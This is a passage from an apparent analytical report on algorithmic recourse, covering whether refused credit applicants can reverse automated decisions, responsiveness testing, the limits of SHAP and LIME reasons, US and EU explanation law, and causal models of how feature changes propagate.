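This tests whether age and sex alone can determine the prediction, not what defendants can do, since nobody can really erase a conviction. For these young men, age and sex do determine it. Outside experts had periodically audited the system without noticing this. The men will eventually age out of the region, but that doesn't help someone whom a judge is sentencing now.

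### Sampling when the list is too long

When features are continuous or the rules are complicated, listing every reachable profile may be impossible. In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon and colleagues draw a random sample of them instead. They define a prediction's responsiveness as the probability that a random feasible action leads to the desired result. For the applicant with five cards, responsiveness is 5/12 under the original model and 0 when a past default weighs −3.

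The sample supports a statistical test of whether responsiveness is below some small threshold τ. If the model refuses every sampled profile, the auditor can conclude that it is, with a probability α of being wrong, as long as the number of samples is more than

log α / log(1 − τ).

If at least a share τ of actions worked, the chance that all n sampled actions fail would be at most (1 − τ)ⁿ. For α = 0.05, the auditor needs 29 samples to show that fewer than 10% of actions work, and 299 to show that fewer than 1% do.

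Cheon and colleagues checked the method on the German data, where they could calculate the true answers. With 30 samples per person and a threshold of 10%, the test flagged 88% of unresponsive predictions, and 0.1% of its results were false alarms.

Sampling can also handle uncertain side effects, such as a change in one account balance that may or may not affect another, but it can't prove that a prediction is fixed. Suppose an applicant needs all ten of her yes-or-no features to be "yes", and she can change each of them freely. Only one of her 1,024 reachable profiles would be approved, so a test with a threshold of 1% would probably flag her as having no recourse. She does have recourse, and an integer program would find it immediately if the model were linear.

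The same caution applies to the paper's largest audit, of models that predict rearrest among 29,400 people released from prison in New York. The researchers allowed prior arrests to fall to zero and programme participation to increase, and used a threshold of 1%. They report that 17.3% of those predicted to be rearrested have fixed predictions. But the 5,084 people they count are 17.3% of the whole dataset, so the share of that group is probably higher.

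### What a lender can do about fixed refusals

The easiest remedy is to choose a different model. On *heloc*, the random forest left 31.3% of refused people without recourse and XGBoost left 22.3%, and XGBoost was slightly more accurate on new data. (The paper's text gives the gap as 11%, but its table gives 9 points.) Kothari and colleagues suggest that developers measure the share of refusals that no action can reverse while tuning a model, as they already measure accuracy. Because the reachable sets don't depend on the model, checking another candidate takes only the time needed to query it.

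Reducing the number of refusals that no action can reverse need not lower a model's accuracy on the training data. The model can keep refusing a person at her current profile, as long as it approves her at some other profile she can reach.

That makes the remedy easy, but it also allows a superficial fix. If nobody in the data has a profile that applicants could reach, a developer can make the model approve that profile without any measured loss of accuracy, even though the lender has no evidence that people with it repay. An auditor should therefore check whether the approved profiles resemble any real borrowers.

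Redefining or removing features goes further. Replacing "ever defaulted" with "recently defaulted" keeps some of the information and gives people who defaulted a chance to qualify later. Dropping the feature is simpler but may reduce accuracy more. Either way, the auditor has to build new reachable sets.

A lender can also train the model to provide recourse from the start. Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2021), in *Learning Models for Actionable Recourse*, adapt adversarial training, which normally teaches a model to resist small changes to its inputs. During training, they look for the feasible change that would most improve a person's prediction, and penalise the model if even that change fails to reverse a refusal. They also guarantee that people will have recourse with high probability, but not that every applicant will, so a lender would still have to check individual cases.

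### Reasons to keep immutable features

Ustun and colleagues say a lender might still want immutable features in a model because they can improve accuracy and are difficult to manipulate.

Cheon and colleagues measured both in an experiment on detecting Twitter bots, where the aim is to *prevent* people from changing their predictions. They defined accuracy as the probability that the model ranks a random bot and a random human in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. They chose between models in four ways.

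| How they chose the model | Accuracy | Predictions open to gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate of 901 models | 0.763 | 60.0% |
| Immutable features only | 0.570 | 0.0% |
| Most accurate model to pass a simplified test for gaming | 0.754 | 57.1% |
| Most accurate model to pass a test with realistic rules | 0.727 | 9.9% |

Using only immutable features eliminated gaming, but the model was barely better than guessing. Testing each model under realistic rules prevented most of the gaming with a much smaller loss of accuracy. The simplified test failed to detect any gaming in a model for which 57.1% of predictions could be gamed.

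Even where manipulation is the main worry, relying only on immutable features is a poor defence. In lending, it would also leave every refused applicant without recourse. The case for including some immutable features is stronger, because a lender can keep their combined penalty small enough for applicants to overcome.

The argument from accuracy has a weakness specific to lending. Lenders learn whether people repay only if they approve them. As Kothari and colleagues note, people with fixed refusals can never produce the data that would show they are creditworthy. In the example of the older reapplicants, 15 of the 42 repaid. Suppose this rose to 30 of 42 among later applicants. The most accurate model would then approve the whole group, but the lender would never find out because it would no longer be lending to any of them. It could find out by approving a few of them at random and recording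 who repays, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

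## Reasons for a refusal compared with ways to reverse it

US credit law and the EU's rules on automated decisions give a refused applicant a right to reasons or an explanation, but neither requires recourse. A lender doesn't have to find an action that would win her approval, or tell her if no such action exists. Reasons are often much less useful than recourse to someone who still wants the loan.

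### What a US lender has to tell her

Congress added the right to reasons to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, a lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision, and anyone it refuses is entitled to the "specific reasons". The lender can send the reasons with the refusal or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

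Regulation B, in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, requires a lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. But under the Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The comment sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

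Lenders also have some choice in how they pick the principal reasons. The comment allows two methods, along with any other that gives similar results. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and picks the factors where she falls furthest below that average. One method uses the average among applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average among all applicants.

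These methods can disagree. For example, on the scorecard from the start of the report, the applicant with five cards and $3,250 of debt got 29 points and needed 47. The averages below are invented.

| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, everyone | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | −45 | −40.5 | 4.5 | −18 | 27 |
| Debt | −26 | −24 | 2 | −16 | 10 |
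| Savings account | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Retirement account | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the notice lists her missing accounts under the first method and her cards and debt under the second. Both notices would be accurate, but she wouldn't learn from either that closing two cards is enough to reverse the refusal.

The CFPB had issued two circulars on these notices. Circular 2022-03 covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of Regulation B's sample notices. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents, and both were still listed in the bureau's *Withdrawn Guidance* in June 2026. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", according to a passage quoted in America's Credit Unions'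 *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but for now the bureau doesn't intend to enforce or rely on the guidance.

The withdrawal didn't change the Act or the regulation. The reasons must still accurately describe the factors the lender scored, and the comment makes no exception for complicated models.

### What EU law adds

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. A lender can still make such decisions if, for example, the contract requires it or the applicant has explicitly consented. The applicant can then give her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

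The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

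The Court held that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her the extent to which a variation in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

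This comes closer to recourse than any of the other rules, but it still falls short. The Court offered it as one acceptable form of explanation, without requiring it, and didn't limit the variations to changes a person could make. An expert in the case listed date of birth, address and sex among the kinds of data involved, so a company might comply by telling CK that it would have accepted her if she were ten years older. She can't change her age, though the information could help her contest the decision, which the Court describes as the main purpose of the right.

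The EU AI Act's *Article 86* creates a separate right to an explanation of decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems. These include systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, as the leasing industry body Leaseurope notes. The person can ask for the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Again, the explanation doesn't have to include a way to reverse the decision.

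Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The obligations for this class of high-risk system now start on 2 December 2027, according to an independent guide also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The guide lists eleven changes and doesn't mention Article 86. The Act's general start date didn't change, according to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), so the right probably applies already. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that this category has no practical effect until the rules for it begin.

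### How a true reason can be useless

A lender could truthfully give the applicant in the card-and-savings model three reasons: her number of credit cards, her past default and her lack of a savings account.

If she only opened an account, or only closed two of her five cards, the model would refuse her again. She would have to do both, or close all five cards, and the notice doesn't include that information.

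If a past default subtracted 3 points instead of 1, nothing she did would reverse the refusal, but the notice would read the same, so she could not tell which situation she was in.

A notice that lists the reasons for a refusal can also reveal that the lender used wrong information or a protected characteristic, as Cheon and colleagues note in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*. But, as with counterfactual explanations, one list can't be expected both to support an applicant's complaint and to help her with her next application.

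### Scoring features by whether changing them works

Cheon and colleagues propose choosing the features in a notice by their responsiveness scores. The responsiveness score of a feature is the share of feasible changes to it that would lead to approval:

μⱼ(x) = (approved profiles in Rⱼ(x)) / (all profiles in Rⱼ(x)).

Rⱼ(x) is the part of the person's reachable set that she can get to by changing feature j, including any side effects of that change.

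Their small example is a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor, whom a model refuses.

| What she changes | Profiles she can reach | Model's decision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 2, 1 or 0 loans | approve, refuse, approve | 2/3 |
| Guarantor | has a guarantor | approve | 1 |
| Age | none | – | 0 |

A notice based on these scores would list the guarantor first, then the loans, and leave out her age. If every score is zero, either no action works or she has to change several features together. In the first case, the paper suggests withholding the explanation and alerting the developers or a regulator. In the second, it suggests a warning that changing one feature at a time may not be enough.

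The score is easy to calculate and works with any model, but it equals her chance of success only if she picks a change at random. A real borrower with three loans would probably pay off one and reapply, which works here. A more cautious borrower might pay off two, and the model would refuse her.

The paper also describes the score as an upper bound when the auditor includes only constraints that nobody disputes, but a further constraint can raise the score. If this borrower can afford to pay off only one loan, the failed option disappears and her score for loans rises from 2/3 to 1. A score of zero does stay zero, because removing options can't create one that works.

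A version of the score that accounts for difficulty also has a problem. As printed, it adds up the difficulty of the successful changes to each feature. A feature whose changes never lead to approval would score 0, while one with many difficult routes to approval would score highly. Choosing the lowest scores would therefore pick useless features, and choosing the highest would favour features that are hard to change.

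Looking at features one at a time can also hide the best option. In the card-and-savings model, only one of the five possible changes to the number of cards works, which is closing all five, so cards score 0.2. The savings account scores 0. A notice based on these scores would list only the cards and omit the easiest action, which a flipset would have included.

### What SHAP and LIME leave out

According to Cheon and colleagues, many lenders choose their principal reasons with one of two general-purpose methods, SHAP or LIME. SHAP divides the difference between a person's prediction and a baseline prediction among the features. Each feature's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions of the lender's model for profiles similar to the person's, and uses the simple model's weights to measure each feature's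 importance.

Neither method takes into account what the person can change. To see how much this matters, the researchers generated notices for everyone refused by models trained on three lending datasets. Each SHAP or LIME notice named four features. The table shows how many refused people could get approved by changing one feature, how many needed to change several, and how often the notices named no feature that would reverse the refusal if changed alone. "SHAP, changeable" is a version of SHAP limited to features people can change in principle.

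| Dataset and model | One feature is enough | Several needed | No action works | SHAP: none helps | LIME: none helps | SHAP, changeable: none helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heloc, logistic regression | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 77.3% | 92.7% | 70.3% |
| heloc, XGBoost | 25.3% | 21.6% | 53.1% | 82.3% | 93.2% | 79.6% |
| German, logistic regression | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% | 100.0% | 91.7% | 65.1% |
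| German, XGBoost | 68.2% | 20.0% | 11.8% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 67.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 46.8% | 65.5% | 33.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 76.0% | 12.5% | 11.5% | 43.3% | 41.8% | 30.6% |

The headline figures for *heloc* are a little unfair to SHAP and LIME. With logistic regression, 59.0% of refused people had no single feature that would help, so any method that sent everyone a notice would fail at least that often. It is fairer to judge the methods on the other 41.0%, for whom SHAP named a helpful feature about 55% of the time and LIME about 18%. The test also counts a notice as a failure if it names two features that would work only in combination, though some applicants might have worked out that they needed to change both.

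The German results are harder to excuse because nearly three quarters of the people refused by logistic regression could have won approval by changing one feature, yet SHAP didn't identify a helpful one for any of them. Leaving out unchangeable features helped a lot, but about two thirds of the notices were still useless as advice, because a person may be able to change a feature but not by enough to win approval.

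By design, notices based on responsiveness scores listed only features that a person could change to reverse the refusal. They also listed fewer features, an average of 2.3 for *heloc* with logistic regression, where 59.0% of refused people got no notice.

Cheon and colleagues' claim that lenders can readily use their method in place of SHAP and LIME to comply with the rules looks wrong for the US. Everyone a lender refuses is entitled to reasons, including people whom no action would help, and under the CFPB's comment a lender may not leave out any principal reason. If a past default was a principal reason, the notice has to mention it, even though its responsiveness score is zero. A lender could comply by sending the principal reasons and, separately, the changes that would lead to approval.

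### The right feature and the wrong amount

A notice that names a helpful feature can still mislead if it omits how much that feature must change. In a further test, the researchers trained an XGBoost model on the exact values in *Give Me Some Credit*. For each of the 23,459 people the model refused, they sampled 500 possible changes to each changeable feature.

One applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The model would approve her if she cut this to below 50.4%, or to between 65.1% and 67.7%. If her notice gave "credit use" as the reason for refusal, she could cut it to 55% and be refused again, even though the model would have approved her at 66%.

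Another applicant earned $4,100 a month, and the only change to income that would win approval was a cut of at least $581. Income appeared in 48.1% of the SHAP notices, but changing it alone would have won approval in only 20.6% of those cases. Regulation B doesn't require a notice to state which way a factor would have to change, and hardly anyone who read "monthly income" would think of earning less.

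Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME notices named even one feature that could reverse the refusal by itself, continued to do so past some threshold, and had to change in the direction most people would expect. No notice named only such features.

Better notices would only partly solve this. A flipset could accurately list a pay cut as a way for the second applicant to reverse the refusal, but a lender whose model produces such advice should probably fix the model. It could use a linear model, in which each feature always moves the score in the same direction, and check that those directions make sense. Searching for recourse before deployment would reveal the problem while it was still easy to correct.

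### The case for a duty

Ustun and colleagues think people should have some agency over decisions like these. They suggest adding a flipset to the adverse action notice so that refused applicants know exactly which changes would win approval.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's argument from agency supports the same conclusion, because it requires recourse that people know about and can rely on. A list of principal reasons meets neither condition.

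A law could require lenders to *disclose* recourse, by telling each refused applicant what would get her approved or that nothing would. It could go further and require them to *provide* it, by using only models that leave everyone with a feasible action. Disclosure seems much easier to justify, because searching for a feasible action takes a fraction of a second for a linear model and the lender can go on refusing the same people. Even an applicant who learns that nothing would work benefits, because she can stop trying and apply elsewhere.

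A duty to provide recourse would change who can get a loan, and might force the lender to give less weight to a feature that predicts default. A lender could also easily comply formally by using a model that requires absurdly large changes. The law would therefore need to limit how difficult the required changes can be, but there is no agreed way to compare the difficulty of changing different features.

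Ustun and colleagues suggest that, as a first check, an impact assessment should ask whether people can alter all of a model's features, regardless of their current values. If they can, and the model is linear and approves at least some people, then everyone it refuses could reverse the decision. Most credit models use features that people can't always alter, such as past defaults, so the regulator would need a proper audit.

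### Could a rival copy the model?

Lenders can object that flipsets would reveal their models. This is a real risk for a simple linear model. Two flipsets are enough to copy the scorecard at the start of the report.

The applicant with five cards has three options, and each brings her exactly to the threshold. A rival who sees them learns that closing two cards, paying off $2,250 of debt and opening both accounts are worth the same number of points. Suppose that a second refused applicant has six cards, $1,000 of debt and neither account, and that her flipset says a savings account alone would be enough. The rival now has four equations:

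1. w₀ + 3w(cards) + 3.25w(debt) = 0
2. w₀ + 5w(cards) + 1w(debt) = 0
3. w₀ + 5w(cards) + 3.25w(debt) + w(savings) + w(retirement) = 0
4. w₀ + 6w(cards) + 1w(debt) + w(savings) = 0

Here w₀ is the constant minus the threshold, and debt is in thousands of dollars. Multiplying all five unknowns by the same positive number doesn't change any decision, so four equations are enough to find their ratio. That ratio is 53 : −9 : −8 : 9 : 9, and it reproduces every approval and refusal.

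A rival can generally copy a linear model with d features from d independent profiles that lie exactly on the threshold. The changes in real flipsets usually take a profile slightly past the threshold, so the rival would need more flipsets to get accurate weights. This method does not work for a large nonlinear model, and copying one could take a huge number of flipsets.

The lender can also make copying harder by rounding. Telling an applicant to pay off $2,500 instead of $2,250 makes the equations less exact, but it requires her to do slightly more than necessary. Choudhury and colleagues found that rounding made little difference to which plans people chose, which suggests that modest rounding wouldn't deter many applicants.

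The Court of Justice of the European Union faced a similar conflict in the Austrian case. Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets meant it did not have to tell CK anything more, and Austrian law generally denied access in such cases. The court rejected that blanket rule. A company that wants to keep information secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. For recourse, a lender could similarly give each applicant a short flipset and give the regulator the whole model.

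### Could applicants game it?

A flipset might also help people look creditworthy without making them more likely to repay. The applicant with five cards could open two accounts, leave them empty and get her loan. If enough people did this, having an account would no longer predict repayment, and the lender would lose money or change the model.

However, secrecy gives a lender only limited protection. Regulation B already requires the lender to name its principal reasons for a refusal, and "no retirement account" is a fairly strong hint that opening one would help. A lender worried that applicants will open empty accounts would do better to score the balance or how long the applicant has held the account. The objection is stronger when a feature is useful mainly because applicants don't know that it counts. Such a feature is a poor basis for a model whose reasons must be disclosed, but replacing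 it would lose some accuracy.

### Who chooses the advice?

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan object that any notice that highlights some features leaves others out, and that whoever writes it decides which. They argue that this gives lenders unchecked power over the people they refuse.

If the lender also sells savings and retirement accounts, it could tell the applicant with five cards to open both and not mention that closing two cards would work just as well. The advice would be accurate, but she would have no way of knowing that it was also meant to sell her accounts. A lender could even steer different groups towards different options without telling anyone anything false.

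The usual remedy would be a fixed rule, such as always showing the easiest action under a published cost function. This is better than letting the lender pick freely, and an auditor with access to the model could rerun the program to check that the lender followed the rule. But somebody still has to choose the cost function and the set of allowed actions. With the invented percentiles used earlier, opening the two accounts came out as the hardest of her three options, and a lender that preferred a different ranking could have picked a different measure.

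The lender could instead show her every option and let her decide. That removes most of the lender's discretion but reveals more of the model. Barocas and his co-authors identify this tension between making explanations useful and keeping the model hidden, and it has no neat solution. Showing the applicant several different options, and showing a regulator the complete list, seems like a reasonable compromise.

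"The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons" describes a paradox about autonomy. Telling applicants how to reverse a refusal is meant to respect their freedom to run their own lives, but to give advice that fits an applicant's life, the lender has to learn a lot about it. It might need to know whether she has a relative who could act as guarantor, or whether she could work more hours. If the lender offers several options, she can choose one that suits her, and the lender needs to know less.

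### Who does the work?

A duty to offer recourse could also give lenders an excuse. Once a lender has given an applicant a list of changes, it can blame the applicant for not making them, even if the model was unreasonable. Applicants also have to do the work, which is hardest for people with little time or money, and they take the risk, because they have to pay off the debt or close the cards before they know whether the lender will approve them.

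A duty to disclose doesn't oblige applicants to act, and those who are refused already make changes based on vaguer information. Telling someone that she needs to pay off $2,250 at least spares her from closing the wrong account or paying off too little. The objection is much more serious if lenders or regulators treat a flipset as proof that a refusal was fair. To prevent that, the law would have to let an applicant who believes the lender discriminated against her contest the decision without first following the lender's advice.

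## How one change brings about others

The methods described so far apply a list of changes to a person's features and assume that every other feature stays the same unless an exact rule links it to one of the changes, as with age and account history. But many features change together without an exact rule. Someone who earns more will usually save more and will probably spend more too.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that a list of new feature values describes the profile an applicant needs, but not how to reach it. When she changes one feature, she also changes others, so she may end up with a different profile from the one the software tested.

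### A helpful side effect and a harmful one

Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income plus twice their savings is at least 75, in thousands of dollars, and that savings equal a quarter of income. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 10 scores 60, which is 15 points short.

Software that treats the two features as independent would recommend raising her income by $15,000. But each extra $1,000 of income also brings $250 of savings, so it adds 1.5 points instead of 1. A raise of $10,000 is enough, because it brings her score to 50 + 2 × 12.5 = 75. The software's recommendation would still get her the loan, but the raise would be 50% larger than she needs.

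The same mistake can also make the advice fail. Suppose another lender requires income to exceed spending by at least 15. An applicant who earns 40 and spends 30 is 5 short, so the software recommends a raise of 5. If she spends 60 cents of each extra dollar, the raise widens the gap by only 2, to 12, and the lender refuses her again. She needs a raise of 12.5, which would bring her income to 52.5 and her spending to 37.5.

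Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give a similar example. In general, someone who spends a share α of each extra dollar needs a raise of

shortfall / (1 − α).

If she spends the whole raise, no raise is large enough.

The original advice would work if she took the raise of 5 and also held her spending at 30. But the advice doesn't include this second task, which may be harder than the first. Karimi and colleagues prove that a person generally reaches the exact profile the software computed only if the features she acts on don't affect any others.

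### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable:

Xᵣ := fᵣ(causes of Xᵣ, Uᵣ).

Uᵣ stands for all the unobserved factors that affect Xᵣ. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives the causal graph. In the savings example, the model is

- income := U₁
- savings := 0.25 × income + U₂

The symbol := means that the right side produces the left side, not the reverse. A raise increases her savings, but a gift paid into her savings account doesn't increase her income.

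An intervention replaces one of the equations. For example, do(income := 46) sets income to 46 and leaves the savings equation alone. To work out what an intervention would do for a particular person, researchers use three steps from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Take an applicant who earns 40 but has savings of 13, and so scores 66:

1. **Abduction:** infer her unobserved factors. A quarter of her income is 10, so U₂ must be 3. She may be frugal, or she may have inherited some money.
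2. **Action:** replace the income equation with income := 46.
3. **Prediction:** recalculate everything else with the same U₂. Her savings become 11.5 + 3 = 14.5, and her score is 46 + 29 = 75, which is enough.

Causal recourse means finding the lowest-cost intervention that reverses the refusal. In symbols, it is the intervention A that minimises cost(A; x) subject to f(x_A) = +1, where x_A is the profile that the three steps produce. The cost covers only what the person does herself. Beretta points out that when someone changes jobs, the resulting change in salary adds no cost.

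When all the equations are linear and each action adds an amount to a feature, the effects add up. The integer program of Ustun and colleagues could then account for side effects if the auditor changed the weights. Income's weight would be 1.5 instead of 1 in the savings example, and 0.4 in the spending example.

An intervention can also add to an equation instead of replacing it. Suppose the applicant with savings of 10 gets a raise of 4 and a gift of 4.5 from her parents. If she keeps saving a quarter of her income, her savings reach 10 + 1 + 4.5 = 15.5 and she scores exactly 75. Replacing the savings equation with a fixed value of 14.5 would give her only 73. Karimi and colleagues allow both kinds of intervention and say that the modeller should choose between them based on what the variable means.

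Causal models can also represent features that change without anyone acting on them directly, such as a credit score. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* applies this idea to savings. One person can increase her savings by selling some possessions, while another can do so only by earning more. An action set that permits higher savings without specifying how treats these two people the same.

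### How much effort causal advice saves

Karimi and colleagues tested their method on the German credit data, using four features: sex, age, loan amount and repayment period. One refused applicant was a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months. The easiest plan that ignored causal links between features was to wait six years. The plan that accounted for them was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the paper's measure, this plan took 42% less effort.

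Across 50 people who had been refused, the plans that ignored causes took an average of 39% more effort than the causal plans under logistic regression, and 65% more under a decision tree. The researchers estimated the causal equations by linear regression and used them both to choose the plans and to judge them, so the savings are real only if the equations are right.

The paper also proves that causal recourse never costs more than a plan that ignores causes. If both plans work, this is true by definition, because causal recourse is the lowest-cost plan that works. But the paper's stated condition is too weak, because it requires only that the other plan appear to work when side effects are ignored. In the spending example, the plan that ignores causes costs less than the causal one (a raise of 5 instead of 12.5) but doesn't work.

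### What to do without the equations

Lenders don't have the true equations for how a person's features affect one another. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that without these equations nobody can generally guarantee recourse, however much data they collect, unless the features a person acts on affect no others.

An example adapted from Plečko and colleagues shows why. Suppose a person's test score without a course is U, which varies symmetrically around zero, and the pass mark is 1. Her score with the course is 1 + U under one model and 1 − U under another. Someone who scored 0.5 without the course would get 1.5 and pass under the first model, but would get 0.5 and fail under the second. Yet both models produce the same distribution of scores among people who take the course, and the same among people who don't. Even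 a randomised trial couldn't show which model is right, because it measures each participant's score either with the course or without it.

Karimi and colleagues therefore propose two methods that aim for a high probability of approval. Both require the correct causal graph and assume that no hidden factor affects more than one variable.

The individual form keeps the three steps but replaces the single set of equations with a whole range of equations that fit the data, weighted by how well they fit. It assumes that the unobserved factors add to the rest of each equation and follow a bell curve. The result is a range of possible profiles for the person. If the model's output runs from 0 to 1 and the lender approves at 0.5, the action must satisfy

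average output ≥ 0.5 + γ × (standard deviation of the output).

A larger γ gives a wider margin of safety, usually at a higher cost.

The subpopulation form estimates the action's average outcome for people who match the applicant on every feature the action doesn't affect. It requires no assumption about the shape of the equations, but it leaves out what can be inferred about the applicant from her own savings. The table shows the consequences for three people who each earn 40, when income plus twice savings must reach 75. The subpopulation advice here has no safety margin.

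| Savings now | Score now | Raise she needs | Raise advised by the subpopulation form | Score after that raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 66 | 6 | 10 | 81 |
| 10 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 75 |
| 7 | 54 | 14 | 10 | 69 |

The good saver does more than she has to, and the poor saver follows the advice and is still 6 points short.

The researchers tested these methods on simulated loan applicants with seven features, using equations they wrote themselves. All the methods had the correct causal graph. Costs are percentages of the features' ranges.

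| Method | Valid, logistic regression | Mean cost, logistic regression | Valid, neural network | Valid, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 | 100% | 100% |
| One set of linear equations, estimated | 19% | 15.4 | 80% | 94% |
| One set of flexible equations, estimated | 41% | 15.6 | 87% | 92% |
| Individual form, many equations | 100% | 18.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Subpopulation form | 94% | 23.7 | 95% | 100% |

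With logistic regression, advice based on a single estimated set of linear equations failed for 81% of people, even though the causal graph was right. The advice probably failed because the least demanding action takes a person only just to the threshold, so a small error in the equations can leave her below it.

The individual form fixed this with 14% more effort than the true equations required, and the subpopulation form mostly fixed it with 50% more. But both forms had a safety margin that the single sets of equations lacked, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the margin alone. The paper reports that smaller margins lowered validity, especially for the subpopulation form.

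The individual form can also perform worse if its assumptions are wrong. In a smaller simulation where the effects of unobserved factors weren't simply added to the other effects, the individual form was valid for 95% of people and the subpopulation form was valid for all of them.

### When a person's circumstances change

The individual form assumes that the applicant's unobserved circumstances will be the same when she reapplies. Karimi and colleagues recognised that these might change between loan applications, and suggested the subpopulation form for such cases. But that form discards everything her affected features reveal about her. Plečko and colleagues propose an intermediate form that splits the unobserved factors into a part that stays fixed and a part that can change.

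In one example, a student fails an exam and is considering going to office hours before the resit. Her score is 1 point for attending, plus twice her ability, minus her stress, plus her sleep. The last three are unobserved, and each follows a standard bell curve around zero. The pass mark is 1, and she scored 0 without attending. If everything unobserved stayed the same, office hours would bring her score to exactly 1 and she would certainly pass. If her ability stays the same but her stress and sleep are drawn again from their bell curves, her chance of passing is only 50%.

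The change in assumption can also raise someone's estimated chance of passing. By the same arithmetic, a student who scored −3 would be certain to fail again if nothing unobserved changed. If stress and sleep vary, she has about a 14% chance of passing, because her low score was probably due in part to bad luck.

The new goal is to find the cheapest action for which the probability of approval, given everything recorded about the person beforehand, reaches a chosen level. Ordinary data from before anyone acts can help with this under a condition that the paper calls post-recourse stability, which has two parts:

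- For features that the action doesn't affect, the unobserved factors stay the same.
- For features that it does affect, the fixed part stays the same and the changeable part varies as it did before.

The condition fails if, for example, students are more stressed at resits, or do better because they have practised. When it holds, people who raise their income to 50 will have the same spread of savings as people who already earned 50, so a lender can estimate that spread from its existing records.

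What those records can't reveal is where in the spread a particular person will land. The method describes this with her rank, meaning the share of people with the same income who save no more than she does. A number called τ measures how closely her new rank follows her old one. At τ = 1 she keeps her rank exactly, which in the savings example gives the individual form. At τ = 0 her old rank has no bearing on the new one, which gives the subpopulation form. For values in between, the researchers use a standard formula called Frank's copula. (The paper states that a person's expected new rank then equals her old one. In fact it lies closer to the middle.)

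Without records of people before and after they acted, a lender has to try several values of τ and see how much the answer changes. With such records, it can estimate τ and test whether the formula fits. The test measures the gap between the observed pairs of ranks and those the formula predicts, then simulates the gaps that chance alone would produce. It allows for errors in estimating the ranks and for the fact that only refused people have a reason to act.

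If the formula fails the test, a third method avoids both the formula and the stability condition by predicting each affected feature directly from its old value and the old and new values of its causes. This method requires many more before-and-after records.

The experiments used data on 10,459 applicants for home-equity credit. In one, the researchers took refused applicants who had often paid late and had high card balances, and simulated an improvement in both. The range of predicted outcomes widened as τ fell from 1 to 0.7, so a person's estimated chance of approval depended on τ, which the lender could only guess.

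The other experiments also required simulating the before-and-after records. With 500 records, the test behaved correctly when Frank's copula was true, and usually rejected it when everyone's rank rose after they acted. In the second case, the third method came closest to the true outcomes, followed by a method that ignored people's earlier values, and then by the one that relied on the false formula.

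This framework addresses a better question than the earlier ones because a lender can check a forecast of what will happen when someone reapplies, whereas nobody can directly check a claim about what would have happened if everything unobserved had stayed the same. But the framework hasn't yet been tried on real people who followed advice. In real records, the people who act are probably more motivated than those who don't, a problem the simulations left out. Plečko and colleagues can correct for this if the decision to act depends only on recorded features, and they leave other cases to future work.

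### Is a guessed graph better than none?

All these methods need a causal graph, but lenders rarely know theirs. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a review, repeats the warning that causal models are very hard to extract from data and an incomplete one can produce wrong counterfactuals. In the home-equity experiments, the researchers put the features into ordered groups and assumed that each group affects all the later ones.

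Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera accept the criticism but say that it applies to any method that recommends actions. A method that treats features as independent assumes a graph with no arrows between them, which is almost certainly wrong for income and savings. The 2020 paper on imperfect knowledge adds that applicants and lenders can inspect and dispute a graph but may not notice an unstated assumption.

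I think this reply is right, but it doesn't show that a lender using a guessed graph, which may be partly wrong, would get more people approved than one that ignored side effects. The experiments on imperfect knowledge didn't test this. They left out methods that treat features as independent, because the researchers saw no natural way to compare them, and they gave every causal method the correct graph.

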